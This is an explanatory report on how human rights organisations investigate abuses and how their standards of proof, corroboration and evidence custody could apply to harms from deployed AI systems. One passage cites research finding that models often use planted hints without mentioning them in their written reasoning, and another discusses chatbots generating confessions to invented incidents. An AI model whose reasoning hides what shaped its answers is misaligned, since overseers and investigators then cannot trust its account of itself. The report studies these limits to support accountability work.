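# Human rights monitoring methods and the documentation of harms caused by deployed AI systems

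## How human rights organisations investigate and publish

Human rights monitoring is the collection, checking and publication of evidence about how governments, armed groups and companies treat people. United Nations bodies do some of this work, and non-governmental organisations do much of the rest. The best known of these are Amnesty International, founded in London in 1961, and Human Rights Watch (HRW), founded in New York in 1978. Neither can search a ministry or order a witness to speak. Their findings matter only to the extent that courts, journalists and governments believe them, so over several decades both have developed methods meant to make their work credible. They developed these methods for cases with victims or witnesses and places a researcher could visit.

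Artificial intelligence (AI) is now used in many of the decisions that these organisations monitor. Governments use automated systems to flag welfare claimants for fraud checks and to sort visa applications, armies use them to help pick targets, and companies offer chatbots to the public. Some of these systems harm people, and the evidence tends to consist of computer records, test results and statistics about outcomes, much of it held by the company or public body that ran the system. Determining whether civil society can document such harms independently requires a fairly exact understanding of existing methods.

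### Monitoring, fact-finding, auditing and prosecution

The word "monitoring" covers activities with different purposes. In monitoring proper, researchers follow a country or an issue for years, through the press and local contacts, and notice when something changes. Fact-finding starts from an event or an alleged pattern and ends with a statement of what happened and which rule it broke. An audit measures a system or an institution against a set criterion, such as whether a scoring program flags women more often than men in the same circumstances, and auditors can complete one without meeting any victims. Police, prosecutors and international courts conduct criminal investigations, in which they can seize documents and compel testimony, and must prove the guilt of particular people. HRW and Amnesty mostly do fact-finding, and they often end by calling for a criminal investigation.

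Lawyers usually speak of human rights violations by states and abuses by companies, because human rights treaties bind the states that join them and companies cannot join. The UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which the Human Rights Council endorsed in 2011, give companies a responsibility to respect human rights and to look for and remedy harm in their operations, but the principles are not a treaty. Amnesty International's *Algorithmic Accountability Toolkit*, a December 2025 guide to investigating automated systems in the public sector, covers the duties of both states and companies. A single harm in that sector may involve both an agency that used a program and the firm that sold it.

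### From the choice of a case to the draft

Human Rights Watch's *About Our Research* describes a process centred on field visits. HRW first picks countries and issues where it thinks attention is needed and where it expects to make a difference. Its reports are therefore not a representative sample, and ten reports on one country and none on its neighbour do not show that the neighbour has a better human rights record. Within a topic, HRW sometimes uses statistics to choose where to go. It used HIV infection rates to decide which regions of Russia to visit for research on drug treatment, and school discipline rates to choose districts in Texas for research on corporal punishment.

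Researchers next do background research, except in emergencies, when they try to reach the place at once. They read local and international law, UN data, academic studies and earlier reporting, and they talk to activists, lawyers, doctors and journalists, who also help them find witnesses. At this stage they also frame the suspected abuse in legal terms and start to work out whom to press for a remedy. Planning a campaign before the first interview might bias them towards testimony that fits it, and much of the later routine guards against that risk.

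A researcher commonly interviews one person at a time, in private, in a language the person speaks fluently. Privacy protects the witness and keeps one person's account from influencing another's. The researcher explains the purpose, obtains consent, promises confidentiality and makes clear that the person may stop at any time. The researcher then asks for details such as names, ages, places and times, which help to separate what the person saw from what they heard about, and may return to a point later in the interview to check whether the answer is consistent.

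The researcher then asks other witnesses about the same incident. HRW reasons that several people are unlikely to give the same details if the details are false. This holds as long as the witnesses have not discussed the incident with each other or watched the same broadcast. The amount of agreement needed depends on the standard of proof, which is how strongly the evidence must support a claim before an investigator states it as a finding.

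HRW trains its researchers not to rely on interviews alone. They photograph injuries, document spent ammunition casings and measure bomb craters. Where a government keeps them out, they telephone witnesses, meet people who have just crossed the border, and buy satellite images of the same village taken on different dates. HRW has also used US sentencing data to show racial disparities in sentences of life without parole for juveniles, and patients' payment records from hospitals in Burundi to show unfair treatment. No single witness could have reported the sentencing disparity, because it appears only across many cases.

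HRW also tries to contact those it accuses, whether officials, commanders or rebel groups, unless doing so would endanger its staff. Many refuse or do not answer. Amnesty International says that investigators who name a company should always give it the chance to respond to the evidence. A reply can correct a mistake before publication, or commit the accused to an account that others can check. If no reply comes, investigators can record that in the report. HRW's divisional directors and its legal and programme offices review the work for accuracy, balance and persuasiveness. These reviewers all work for HRW, and persuasiveness is a criterion for advocacy more than for investigation.

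### The school in Minab

A strike destroyed much of the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab, a town in southern Iran, on the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of a joint US and Israeli air campaign against the country. Human Rights Watch (2026) published its findings on 7 March. Iran had shut down the internet, and the organisation could not safely speak to any witnesses or relatives, but it reached two people who had spoken with some of them.

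Investigators therefore had to rely on digital evidence more than they usually do. According to Human Rights Watch, during a 2022 border conflict between Kyrgyzstan and Tajikistan, researchers worked on the ground while the organisation's Digital Investigations Lab used video, mapping and 3D reconstruction to corroborate eyewitness accounts. For Minab, the lab had few accounts to corroborate. The lab is a team of eight in London, Berlin, Geneva and California, according to The Independent's *The small team taking on war criminals with a laptop* (2026). It began the Minab investigation by searching social media for footage.

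Such footage needs checking before it can be used as evidence, especially since AI-generated pictures of this war had flooded the internet. Amnesty International's *Inside Amnesty's Crisis Evidence Lab* describes its investigators facing the same problem. Investigators often match walls, gates and painted lines in a video with the same features in a satellite image to establish where the video was filmed. HRW verified 14 videos and photographs from the aftermath and four from funerals. It also reviewed about 40 public satellite images from the past 25 years and bought others taken after the attack.

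The researchers inferred from this material that the strike happened between 10:23 a.m., when a satellite image showed the school intact, and 11:47, when the first video of the attack appeared online. Iranian officials put it at about 10:45. The school stood on the edge of a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Images from 2016 showed a new wall between the two and a street entrance with no guard post, and two watchtowers were gone. By August 2017 the yard had a football pitch. At least eight structures, and most likely ten, had taken direct hits, some of which left small round holes in the roof. HRW concluded that the attackers had used accurate guided munitions. This matters legally because it almost rules out the explanation that a missile meant for the barracks went astray.

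HRW was more cautious about the number of dead. Iranian state media reported 168 deaths, which HRW could not verify. HRW matched some of the names on an official list of 57 to photographs and to writing on caskets and body bags, then found 25 more names in other sources. At least 63 of these 82 people appeared to be children. Aerial pictures of the cemetery showed at least 100 new graves, but HRW could not confirm that all of them held people from the school.

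A school is a civilian object unless someone uses it for military purposes, even if there are soldiers next door. HRW found no sign of military use, but said it had been unable to ask anyone who would know. On these facts, it called the attack unlawful and asked for an investigation into whether it was a war crime, which requires that someone acted deliberately or recklessly.

HRW had written to the US and Israeli militaries on 2 March and to the Iranian authorities on 3 March. The Israeli military answered on 3 March that it was "not aware" of any strikes of its own in the area. The others had not replied by publication. HRW did not name the attacker. The report's summary called on both the United States and Israel to assess their responsibility. The body cited a US general's account of American operations along that coast and then addressed the demand to the United States alone, so anyone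 who read only the summary would not have seen how far the evidence pointed towards the United States.

Nine days later, Amnesty International's *USA/Iran* (2026) went further and attributed the strike to the United States. Amnesty's researchers analysed more than 30 satellite images, 28 videos and 30 photographs, consulted a forensic pathologist and interviewed three people with knowledge of the town and the school. One video showed a missile hitting the neighbouring compound. The researchers identified it from its wings and large squared fins as very likely a Tomahawk, a cruise missile that only US forces use in this conflict. Amnesty wrote that it could not verify whether a similar missile had hit the school, but by then it could also point to a *New York Times* report of 11 March that a preliminary US military inquiry had blamed outdated targeting data for the strike.

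The two investigations agree on nearly everything, but they are not fully independent. Both rely on a satellite image from 10:23. HRW also quoted an Iranian teachers' union about the warning to parents, and that union's international representative was one of Amnesty's three interviewees. Amnesty was less careful than HRW with the death toll. It opened its statement by reporting as fact that 168 people were killed, and said only further down that it could not corroborate the number.

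Later work filled some of these gaps. Airwars, a London group that tracks civilian deaths in war, spent months reviewing open sources and identified 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children. It put the total between 157 and 168, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Human Rights Watch (HRW) updated its position in a new statement dated 12 March, *Iran* (2026). By then the *Times* had identified the attacker, and HRW concluded that the reported findings showed a violation by the United States, not just a blameless mistake. It asked Congress to examine how the military chooses its targets, including any role AI plays.

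Outsiders could not establish the reason for the error. According to a US official who spoke anonymously to the Associated Press, an analyst had identified the building as a school up to seven years earlier, but the people who developed the targets never learned of it. The evidence for that was in military archives. In a letter of 13 July, senators demanded the complete, unredacted inquiry (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026). In mid-October the Pentagon was planning to withhold its report until after the November elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

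### AI systems and the missing witness

The role of AI in the Minab strike also remained in dispute. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior US officials, the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System, a program that merges intelligence data and supports decisions, to identify priority targets in the campaign. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former military officials and others familiar with the campaign who blamed people, not AI, for the strike on the school. The two accounts are compatible, because a program can pass along an outdated database entry that people failed to correct. Whether AI contributed in such a case depends partly on how "contributed" is defined. By mid-July the US Department of Defense had still issued no official statement on the strike, according to *AI-Enabled Targeting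 and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (Woodcock and Dorsey, 2026).

A model is a mathematical function with a very large number of values, which its developer adjusts by running it on examples until its results are good enough. It may turn a benefit claimant's file into a risk score, or a question into a paragraph of text. A system consists of the model, other software, databases, screens, and the staff who act on the results. Amnesty prefers the word "system" because it includes people as well as code. The developer builds the model or system, and the deployer, which may be a different company or a public agency, uses it on or for other people.

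A prompt is the input a language model receives. The user types part of it, and the deployer often adds instructions that the user never sees. The output is whatever the model returns, such as a sentence, a score, an image or a command to another program. A log is a computer system's record of its own activity, which may include the inputs, outputs, actions taken, times and software versions. Logs vary a good deal in what they keep, which the developer or deployer usually decides.

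Suppose a scoring system wrongly marks a woman as a likely fraudster and her payments stop. She can describe the letter, the unpaid rent and the unreturned calls, but not the score, which she may not know exists. The caseworker saw a flag on a screen with no reason given, and the engineers who built the model have never heard of her. Each of them could give honest, detailed testimony without having seen the cause. If the system marks women more often than men, that pattern is even harder for any of them to see, because finding it requires comparing many files.

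Users of conversational systems, by contrast, do see the words. But the user is often the only person who saw them, cannot see the hidden instructions or tell which version of the model was running, and in the gravest cases may be dead. A soldier at a checkpoint at least knows what he did, and others may have watched him. An investigator of an AI harm may have many witnesses to the damage but only a log of the event that caused it.

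### Amnesty's case for testimony

Amnesty International's toolkit draws on about three years of its own investigations into state use of automated systems. In it, Amnesty writes that testimony "sits at the heart of any human rights research" and that interviews or focus groups with affected people are the basis of any evidence of algorithmic harm. It also calls sufficient access to information about the system "paramount" and recommends statistical audits where the data allow them. Ideally, an investigation combines testimony with technical analysis and traces the effect on a person back to the design of the system.

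Amnesty argues that people's stories make a harm understandable without technical language. It also argues that work that looks only at the technology can distract from the financial or political motives behind a system, make it harder for affected people to challenge the system, and suggest that a technical fix would solve the problem. Amnesty wants communities to help choose and design the research, and it regards a published report as one step towards changing or ending the system.

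Investigators also interview people for evidence, because they cannot fully establish how a system affected someone's rights without learning what happened in that person's life. Interviews can reveal harms even when an agency refuses all access to its software, and the letters that people received may show that a decision was automated.

The evidential reasons for relying on testimony are good but limited. They show that testimony is the best evidence of a harm and often the first sign of one, but not that it can establish what happened inside a system or whether the system did the same to others. Amnesty acknowledges this limit by advising investigators to pair interviews with documents and data. The toolkit also focuses on public agencies and covers companies mainly as their suppliers. Its guidance relies heavily on freedom of information laws, which generally do not apply to a firm that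 offers a chatbot directly to the public.

### The argument in five premises

People who want to apply human rights methods to AI can start from what human rights organisations already do. Human Rights Watch has used sentencing data to reach findings that no witness had described, and in its work on Minab it reached a legal conclusion without speaking to anyone who was there.

1. The standard of proof in human rights work does not depend on testimony. Logs, test results and outcome data can meet it.
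2. Outsiders can authenticate AI records. They can establish that a log or a transcript is what its holder claims, comes from the stated source and time, and is unaltered.
3. Outsiders can observe how a system behaves, and what effects it has, without access to its code or model.
4. Investigators can tie a particular harm to a particular system, and to a company, public body, state or person that must answer for it.
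5. Outsiders can get the records that this work requires.
6. Therefore, civil society organisations can document harms caused by deployed AI systems independently, without having to take the word of the developer, the deployer or the state.

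## How strong the evidence must be: standards of proof and corroboration

Human rights investigators use different standards of proof, so the first premise, that the standard does not depend on testimony, needs clarifying before anyone can test it. Lawyers distinguish at least five standards, ranked by how sure a person must be before making a finding.

### From suspicion to proof beyond reasonable doubt

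Most of the UN examples in this table come from guidance that OHCHR, the UN human rights office, published in 2015 for commissions of inquiry and fact-finding missions. The UN sets up these temporary bodies of experts to investigate particular situations.

| Standard | What it requires | Who uses it, and for what |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable suspicion | Reliable material, consistent with other verified facts, that tends to show an event happened or a person took part | UN commissions on Darfur (2004), Timor-Leste (2006) and Guinea (2009), to identify suspected perpetrators; police in Europe, to justify an arrest |
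| Reasonable grounds to believe | Reliable information, consistent with other material, that would give an ordinarily prudent person reason to believe the claim | Most UN inquiries, including those on Syria and North Korea, to make findings; judges of the International Criminal Court (ICC), to issue an arrest warrant |
| Balance of probabilities | The claim is more likely true than false | The UN commission on Libya (2011), to find violations; civil courts in common-law countries, to decide lawsuits |
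| Clear and convincing evidence | The claim is highly probable | US courts in grave civil matters, such as ending a parent's rights; the International Court of Justice sets a similar or stricter test before it finds a state responsible for genocide |
| Beyond reasonable doubt | No reasonable explanation consistent with innocence remains | Criminal courts, to convict |

The steps in the table are less even than they look. Only the balance of probabilities has a numerical threshold (above 50%). Lawyers often treat reasonable suspicion and reasonable grounds to believe as nearly the same standard, and both may fall short of "more likely than not". Taken literally, these two standards could let a UN mission publish a finding that it thought slightly more likely to be false than true, though probably few missions do. OHCHR lists a 2010 inquiry into Israeli attacks on an aid flotilla under the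 balance of probabilities, but the inquiry's members wrote that they "felt sure of their conclusions", which sounds closer to the standard used in criminal courts.

The standard is lower outside the courtroom because a mistake there does less harm. A criminal court can send someone to prison, while a UN mission can only report and recommend. The legal scholars Aksenova and Bergsmo point out that fact-finding missions also pursue whatever aims their mandates set. The ICC requires stronger proof as a case proceeds. Its judges need reasonable grounds to believe for an arrest warrant, substantial grounds to send the case to trial, and proof beyond reasonable doubt to convict. The evidence used to obtain a warrant may later be used to convict.

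A standard of proof is a minimum, so a finding made on a low standard may still rest on strong evidence. Zoryan Institute's *UN Commission Concludes Israel is Committing Genocide* makes this point about a 2025 UN report on Gaza. The commission applied a standard of "reasonable grounds to conclude", yet it described some of its evidence of genocidal intent as "fully conclusive". But a commission that states one standard and then uses the language of a stricter one leaves readers unsure which it has met.

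### Degrees of certainty in the Sudan reports

"Reasonable grounds to believe" has become the normal standard of proof at the UN. *Report on Digitally Derived Evidence Used in UN Human Rights Fact-Finding Missions* (Ali, de La Bourdonnaye and colleagues, 2020) studied UN inquiries from 2015 to 2020 that had used digital material, and found that every report examined had adopted this standard. Many of those inquiries treated a claim as meeting it once they had sufficiently corroborated the underlying information. In practice, therefore, whether a claim meets the standard depends largely on the rules on corroboration, because the definition leaves much open.

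The UN Fact-Finding Mission for the Sudan (2025), which investigated the war between the army and the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF), was careful to write "the mission finds" only where the evidence met the standard. It had credible reports that the army and its allies had targeted the Arab Rizeigat community in Sennar, but said that it was still investigating those reports. It found that the RSF had carried out large-scale attacks on civilians, even though it had not settled every figure. Estimates of the dead in an assault on the Zamzam displacement camp, for instance, ranged from 300 to 1,500.

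The UN Fact-Finding Mission for the Sudan (2026) was stricter about genocide, which requires an intent to destroy a group as such. Investigators usually have to infer this intent from conduct. In its report on the city of El Fasher, the mission kept its usual standard but also considered whether there was "clear and fully convincing evidence" of the crime, and whether genocidal intent was the only reasonable explanation for what it had documented. According to Human Rights Watch's *UN Body Finds Hallmarks of Genocide in Darfur* (2026), the mission concluded that the RSF had committed war crimes and crimes against humanity, but reported only "indications pointing to genocide".

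Summaries do not always preserve such distinctions. The mission published a further report in July. ICTJ's *UN Probe Finds Mass Killings, Gang Rapes by Sudan's RSF* (2026) reports that the mission concluded the campaign amounted to genocide. Sudan Tribune's *UN Says Sudan Atrocities Bear 'Markers of Genocide'* (2026) describes the same findings as "distinct markers of genocide", a weaker claim.

### What non-governmental organisations require of themselves

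Human Rights Watch sets no such threshold in its account of its methods. It says it aims to gather enough information to create an accurate picture of what happened, and it describes its techniques without saying how much information is enough. Amnesty International's internal quality rules come a little closer, requiring that "we must be able to back up our conclusions if challenged", as quoted in its *Ukraine Organizational Report* (2023). This rule is useful, but it concerns how staff defend a conclusion and does not specify how certain they must be. OHCHR, by contrast, tells UN commissions to name their standard of proof and explain it in their reports.

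The difference matters to scholars because non-governmental organisations (NGOs) also pass legal judgment. The Geneva Academy's research project *Standards of Proof in Fact Finding* included them among the bodies that have, to some extent, the task of deciding whether someone has broken international law. The best-documented example of what can go wrong is an Amnesty press release of 4 August 2022, which accused Ukrainian forces of endangering civilians by basing themselves in residential areas. After a public outcry, Amnesty asked five specialists in the law of war to review the release.

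Gillard, Heller and colleagues (2023) reached a mixed verdict in *Report of the Legal Review Panel on the Amnesty International Press Release*. Amnesty's researchers had documented at least 42 instances of soldiers operating close to civilians, including 22 involving schools, in 19 towns and villages. The panel considered this finding reasonably substantiated, although it could not check the facts on the ground and judged only whether the material could reasonably lead to it.

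Amnesty concluded that Ukraine had violated the law, which obliges a defending army to protect civilians "to the maximum extent feasible". That conclusion depended on whether the soldiers could have used other places that were just as good militarily. Amnesty's only evidence that they could was its researchers' opinion, and it had no explanation from the Ukrainian military. The panel thought Amnesty could have written that Ukrainian forces "could or might have violated" the law, but that saying they had violated it was too categorical.

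When critics want NGOs to work like courts, NGOs can fairly reply that they often publish because somebody with the power to seize documents ought to investigate. If they waited for proof beyond reasonable doubt, they would usually have to wait for the accused to release its files. The panel asked Amnesty only for conditional language, a fuller legal analysis and a more serious attempt to get answers from Ukraine, not for that much proof. But the NGOs' reply does not answer the narrower complaint that readers have to guess which standard an NGO has applied, when the NGO could state it in a sentence.

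### Several claims in one report

The Amnesty case also shows that a report may prove one claim but not the next. OHCHR separately analyzes whether the event happened, whether it broke the law, and which people or entities were responsible. A report on an AI harm usually needs more than these three steps.

The woman described earlier lost her benefits after a scoring system marked her as a likely fraudster. An investigator might write that an automated system wrongly cut off her payments, that it has done the same to many other women, and that the agency is responsible. Bank statements can show that the payments stopped, and accurate tax records can show that she committed no fraud. To show that a system was involved, the investigator also needs a log, a letter or an official's admission. Even a log showing that the system flagged her would not prove that the flag caused the stop, since a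 caseworker might have stopped the payments anyway. The claim about other women requires data on many claimants, and the claim about the agency requires evidence from the law and probably a contract.

Strong evidence for one claim is easily mistaken for evidence of another. In its press release on Ukraine, Amnesty International said that satellite images corroborated the presence of soldiers near civilians. It later acknowledged that the images instead confirmed destruction around places where its researchers had seen the soldiers themselves. The legal panel also questioned the word "pattern", and Amnesty concluded that it should pay more attention to whether its cases are representative. Dozens of well-documented cases, or a collection of alarming chatbot conversations, can show that something happens repeatedly without showing how common it is.

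The Sudan mission made separate findings on such claims in a September 2026 statement to the Human Rights Council, which appears in UNOG Newsroom's *HRC63* (2026). It found reasonable grounds to believe that both sides had committed serious violations. It also found, by the same standard, that a network linking people and entities in several countries had facilitated the RSF's operations.

Small doubts about each claim also add up. Suppose the investigator is 80% sure that the woman's payments stopped wrongly, 80% sure that the system flagged the file if they did, and 80% sure that the flag caused the stop if both are true. The probability that the whole account is true is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 51%. With a fourth claim of the same strength, about the agency's responsibility, it falls to 41%, so the account is probably wrong somewhere even though each claim is likely to be true. Evidence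 scholars call this the conjunction problem. An organisation cannot eliminate it, but it can state its confidence in each claim separately, so that a reader who doubts the fourth can still rely on the first.

### Corroboration as independence of error

OHCHR advises UN investigators to look for two other independent and reliable sources for any piece of information. One other source may be enough when the original source is reliable and has first-hand knowledge. That other source may be the investigator's own observation, such as seeing scars that fit an account of torture. The UN inquiries that Ali and colleagues studied often distinguished primary information, such as an interview with an eyewitness, from secondary information, such as a second-hand account. Secondary information could support a finding only when combined with primary information.

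The important word in this advice is "independent". Two sources are independent when whatever would make one of them wrong would not also make the other wrong. A small calculation shows how much depends on this. It uses Bayes' rule, which in its simplest form is:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how many times more likely the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose an investigator thinks there is a 20% chance that a chatbot gave a user dangerous medical advice, which is odds of 1 to 4. The user produces a screenshot of the advice, and the investigator judges that such a screenshot is five times more likely to turn up if the chatbot gave the advice than if it did not. Multiplying the odds by five gives 5 to 4, which is a probability of five in nine, or about 56%.

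Now suppose the user was at a public library, and a librarian helping at the computer remembers reading the same reply. If her account is also five times as likely if the claim is true as if it is false, and nothing that could have made the screenshot unreliable would have affected her memory, the odds rise to 25 to 4, a probability of about 86%.

If the user instead sends a second screenshot of the same chat, the probability stays at 56%. Someone who doctored the first image could have doctored the second, and both may leave out the same earlier message that changes the meaning. If the user described the conversation to a friend that evening, the friend's account adds some support, but it still depends on the user's honesty. If, given the screenshot, that account is only twice as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the probability rises to 71%.

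No investigator knows these numbers precisely, and the starting figure matters a lot. Had the investigator begun at 2% instead of 20%, the screenshot and the librarian together would give only 34%. The calculation still helps show why merely counting sources is a mistake. An agency's dashboard, a spreadsheet exported from it and a consultant's report on the spreadsheet may all repeat one faulty database entry, and ten newspapers may have seen the same leaked file. Interviewing witnesses privately helps keep them from repeating one another's accounts.

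OHCHR recognises that there may be no second source for torture or sexual violence, because the victim and the perpetrator may have been the only people present. Investigators may then compare the details of the account with what they know about the place and the methods, and with similar incidents. A private conversation with a chatbot is similar in some ways, and an investigator could compare a disputed transcript with those of other users. The comparison is weaker evidence once the other transcripts have been in the news, because anyone inventing a new one would know what to copy.

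### Digital evidence and the first premise

The usual definitions do not mention witnesses. The inquiry on North Korea asked for "a reliable body of information, consistent with other material", which could include logs as well as interviews. UN practice partly supports this reading. According to Ali and colleagues, several missions placed authenticated video on the same level as interviews with victims and eyewitnesses, and missions that distinguished primary from other information also treated satellite images as primary. One inquiry used satellite images to estimate that fighting had damaged or destroyed about 7,345 structures in parts of South Sudan, a figure no witness could have supplied.

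Digital evidence has also undermined official accounts. Israeli forces said they had targeted a 16-year-old at a protest in Gaza for his "previous activities". The UN inquiry found a video of a man near him urging on the crowd, which suggested that the man was the intended target.

The rule allows findings to rest on evidence other than testimony, but it is less certain that they do in practice, because investigators nearly always had testimony as well. The South Sudan inquiry considered even its own investigators' photographs of a ransacked school alongside witness accounts. For its report on El Fasher, the UN Fact-Finding Mission for the Sudan interviewed 320 witnesses and victims and verified 25 videos. Exceptions include Human Rights Watch's work on Minab and a 2015 inquiry that combined video with satellite images to support its account of destroyed buildings in Gaza, but the evidence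 in both cases was pictures of physical damage.

AI records are a different kind of material. Ali and colleagues closely examined the use of photographs, video, satellite images and social media. They noted that two inquiries had also used phone and audio data, but did not examine how those inquiries weighed it. The missions had more difficulty with written posts than with pictures, and it was unclear when such text would meet the standard of proof. Chat transcripts resemble written posts more than they resemble satellite images. For logs and transcripts, the premise therefore rests on the wording of the standard and an analogy with other digital evidence, without a long record of UN practice to support it yet.

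### Whether anyone can question a log

Cross-examination can expose a witness's lies, poor eyesight or faulty memory, but lawyers can't test a log this way, so trusting one is dangerous. British courts relied on records from Horizon, an accounting system that turned out to have serious faults, to convict hundreds of people who ran local post offices. The records looked precise, and the accused had no practical way to show that they were wrong.

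Human rights work does not depend on cross-examination. The accused rarely gets to question a witness whom an NGO has interviewed in confidence, so the interviewer tests the account instead. There are equivalent tests for a log. An investigator can compare it with bank records or emails, look for gaps and impossible times, ask an engineer what makes the software write a particular entry, and sometimes rerun the software to see whether it writes the same entry. Even in a genuine log, an entry reading "user approved" may mean only that the user failed to untick a box.

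These tests answer the objection only where investigators can carry them out. Several need the cooperation of the company that owns the software, which the Horizon defendants did not have. A log with nothing to compare it with is roughly as strong as the account of one anonymous witness, and investigators should word a finding based on it as cautiously.

### A model's account of itself

A chatbot's explanation of its past conduct is weaker evidence than a witness's testimony, though people often publish such explanations as confessions. Testimony has value because the witness perceived the event, remembers it and can explain how they know. A language model composes its answer from the text it has been given and patterns it learned in training. Unless that text includes the earlier conversation or a log of it, the model may have no record of the event. Even with the record, it cannot reliably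 access the computation that produced the earlier output. The developer may also have replaced the model since then, and a leading question may be enough to elicit the answer it suggests.

Investigators can use Bayes' rule to weigh such a confession. If a system is about as likely to produce one whether or not it discriminated, the likelihood ratio is about one, and a 20% suspicion should stay at about 20%. Investigators can check this by asking the system about an invented incident. If it produces a confession to that too, its confession to the real incident is not evidence that it discriminated.

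UN missions treat state authorities' public admissions of relevant facts as primary information. A company's admission that its system malfunctioned deserves similar weight, because the people who issued it could check the records and had good reason to deny the fault. A chatbot's apology does not deserve that weight, even under the company's logo, because it is generated without access to those records or a motive to deny the fault.

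Many models also write out reasoning before they answer or act. This is better evidence than an explanation produced afterwards, because it dates from the event and can influence what the model does next. But it may still leave out something that influenced the answer or action. Researchers have planted hints to the answer in test questions and found that models often used a hint without mentioning it in their reasoning. An investigator can treat the reasoning as a lead and, if it mentions a file or an instruction, look for that file or instruction.

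None of this applies when the words themselves are the harm. If a chatbot gave a user instructions for hiding an eating disorder, a genuine transcript is direct evidence that it did so, regardless of any explanation the model later generates.

### Investigators who do not know software

A researcher trained in interviewing may be unable to judge a log or a statistical test. Human rights organisations had the same problem with satellite images and bomb fragments, and they hired specialists. The UN inquiry on Myanmar, for example, had its own military and forensic expertise and sought outside advice on digital verification. Readers often cannot tell how well this worked, because the reports give few details. One Gaza inquiry wrote only that it had "authenticated" a particular video.

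Organisations can also fail to act on their experts' objections. Amnesty's Evidence Lab asked for the sentence about satellite images to be removed from the Ukraine press release, but it stayed in. Other staff had raised much the same doubts about the legal conclusions as the outside panel later did. Reviewers had commented by email and in separate conversations, often without knowing what others had already objected to. Amnesty has since recommended giving the people who make the final decision a full record of every concern and how staff resolved it. An engineer who reads logs for a human rights organisation would need the same arrangement, especially if nobody else on the team could spot a mistake.

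## AI logs and transcripts: authenticity, completeness and custody

A finding based on a log or transcript depends on outsiders being able to authenticate AI records. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (OHCHR and UC Berkeley Human Rights Center, 2020), which draws on more than 150 consultations with experts, explains how human rights investigators can turn publicly available online material into evidence. Because most conversations with AI systems are private, the protocol applies directly only to what users publish, such as screenshots and public links, and by analogy to exports and logs.

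### The Berkeley Protocol's procedure

The protocol divides an investigation into six phases, which investigators often repeat as new material raises new questions. They start with online inquiry, searching for material and monitoring sources they already know. They write down their research question, their assumptions, and the search terms and route that led to each useful result. They also consider who their searches might miss. For example, a search for complaints that a chatbot told people to stop their medication will not find those who took the advice and never complained.

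In the preliminary assessment, investigators decide whether to save an item. They ask whether it is relevant, looks reliable and is safe to download, and whether holding it would bring duties under data protection law. They also judge how likely it is to disappear. If a post may disappear soon, they save the best version they can find and verify it afterwards.

The minimum standard for collecting material that may go to court is to save the web address, the page's source code, and a capture of the full page with the date and time. The protocol recommends also saving embedded pictures, surrounding comments, the collector's name, and any metadata, such as the upload time. When someone posts a screenshot of a chatbot's answer, the comments can matter as much as the picture, because people often ask the poster what came before the answer.

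During preservation, investigators securely store an untouched evidentiary copy and analyse working copies. The protocol repeats IT specialists' usual advice to keep three copies, on at least two types of storage, with one copy in a different place.

Verification consists of source, technical and content analysis. In source analysis, investigators try to find out who made the item and whether that person is credible. They describe a copy as the first "found" online, since an earlier one may have circulated in private messages. In technical analysis, they examine the file itself for signs of alteration. In content analysis, they compare what the item shows with facts they can check elsewhere. With a video, they can use buildings and shadows, as in the work on Minab. A chat transcript has neither, but investigators can check whether the buttons, model names and layout in a screenshot match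 the service as it looked on the claimed date.

In the last phase, investigative analysis, they interpret the verified material, draw conclusions and identify gaps.

### What a hash shows

Under the protocol, investigators should give each item a cryptographic hash, a short code that a computer calculates from a file, when they collect it. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns a file of any size into 256 binary digits, usually written as 64 letters and numerals. The same file always gives the same hash, but changing one comma changes about half of the binary digits. There are 2^256 possible hashes, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros, so nobody can make a different file with the same hash by trial and error. Investigators should use the currently accepted standard because older methods have weaknesses. In 2017, for example, researchers produced two different documents with the same SHA-1 hash.

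If an investigator hashes a transcript and later gets the same result, the file has not changed since it was first hashed. But the hashes will also match if the user forged the transcript before then, and a match does not show who wrote the messages or whether any are missing. An investigator who holds both the file and the only copy of the hash could also alter the file and calculate a new hash, so someone else needs to hold the original hash too, such as a lawyer or a timestamping service that signs it with the date.

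The word "authenticity" can obscure this limit. Archivists call an item authentic if it has not changed since they collected it. The Berkeley Protocol uses the word this way in its guidance on preservation, while noting that lawyers use it differently. Readers want to know whether the chatbot wrote the words, but a forged screenshot also counts as authentic in the archivists' sense if the archive has kept it unchanged.

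A chain of custody documents who held an item, when, and what they did to it. According to *Chain of Custody*, a guide for human rights documenters by the Public International Law & Policy Group, courts may admit evidence with an imperfect chain, but judges give more weight to evidence with a strong one. The guide overstates the reliability of metadata when it suggests that a time stamp can verify when someone took a photograph. The time usually comes from the device's clock, which its owner can reset. In chatbot incidents, the chain is usually weakest before an investigator is involved, when a relative may have unlocked the phone and forwarded pictures to a journalist.

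### Six kinds of AI record

AI records differ in who makes them and therefore in who could falsify them. In the table, an application programming interface (API) is a channel through which software sends requests to a model.

| Record | Who makes it | How someone could alter it | What it usually omits | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | The user | Edit the image, or change the words on the page before taking it | Everything off screen, often including the date and model | Watch the user reload the conversation |
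| Public share link | The developer's server, at the user's request | Imitate the page at a similar web address | Stored memory, custom instructions, hidden instructions | Open it at the developer's own address and save it |
| User's data export | The developer's server, at the user's request | Edit the file after downloading it | Deleted chats, most hidden instructions | Watch the user request a second export |
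| API record | The software that sent the request | Edit the file, or invent earlier answers in the request | Filters and other changes on the developer's side | Ask the developer to look up the request number |
| Deployer's log | The deployer's software | Change the database | Whatever the deployer chose not to keep | Compare it with letters, emails and users' copies |
| Developer's server log | The developer's software | Change the database | Expired records, and what the user did elsewhere | Compare it with copies from several users |

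Screenshots of chatbot conversations are easy to fake. Web browsers include developer tools that let anyone change the words displayed on a page, so a person can rewrite the chatbot's answer and then take a screenshot. Technical analysis of the image will find no editing, because the text was changed before the image was made. Asking the user to reload the conversation during a video call is more useful, because the text then comes fresh from the server.

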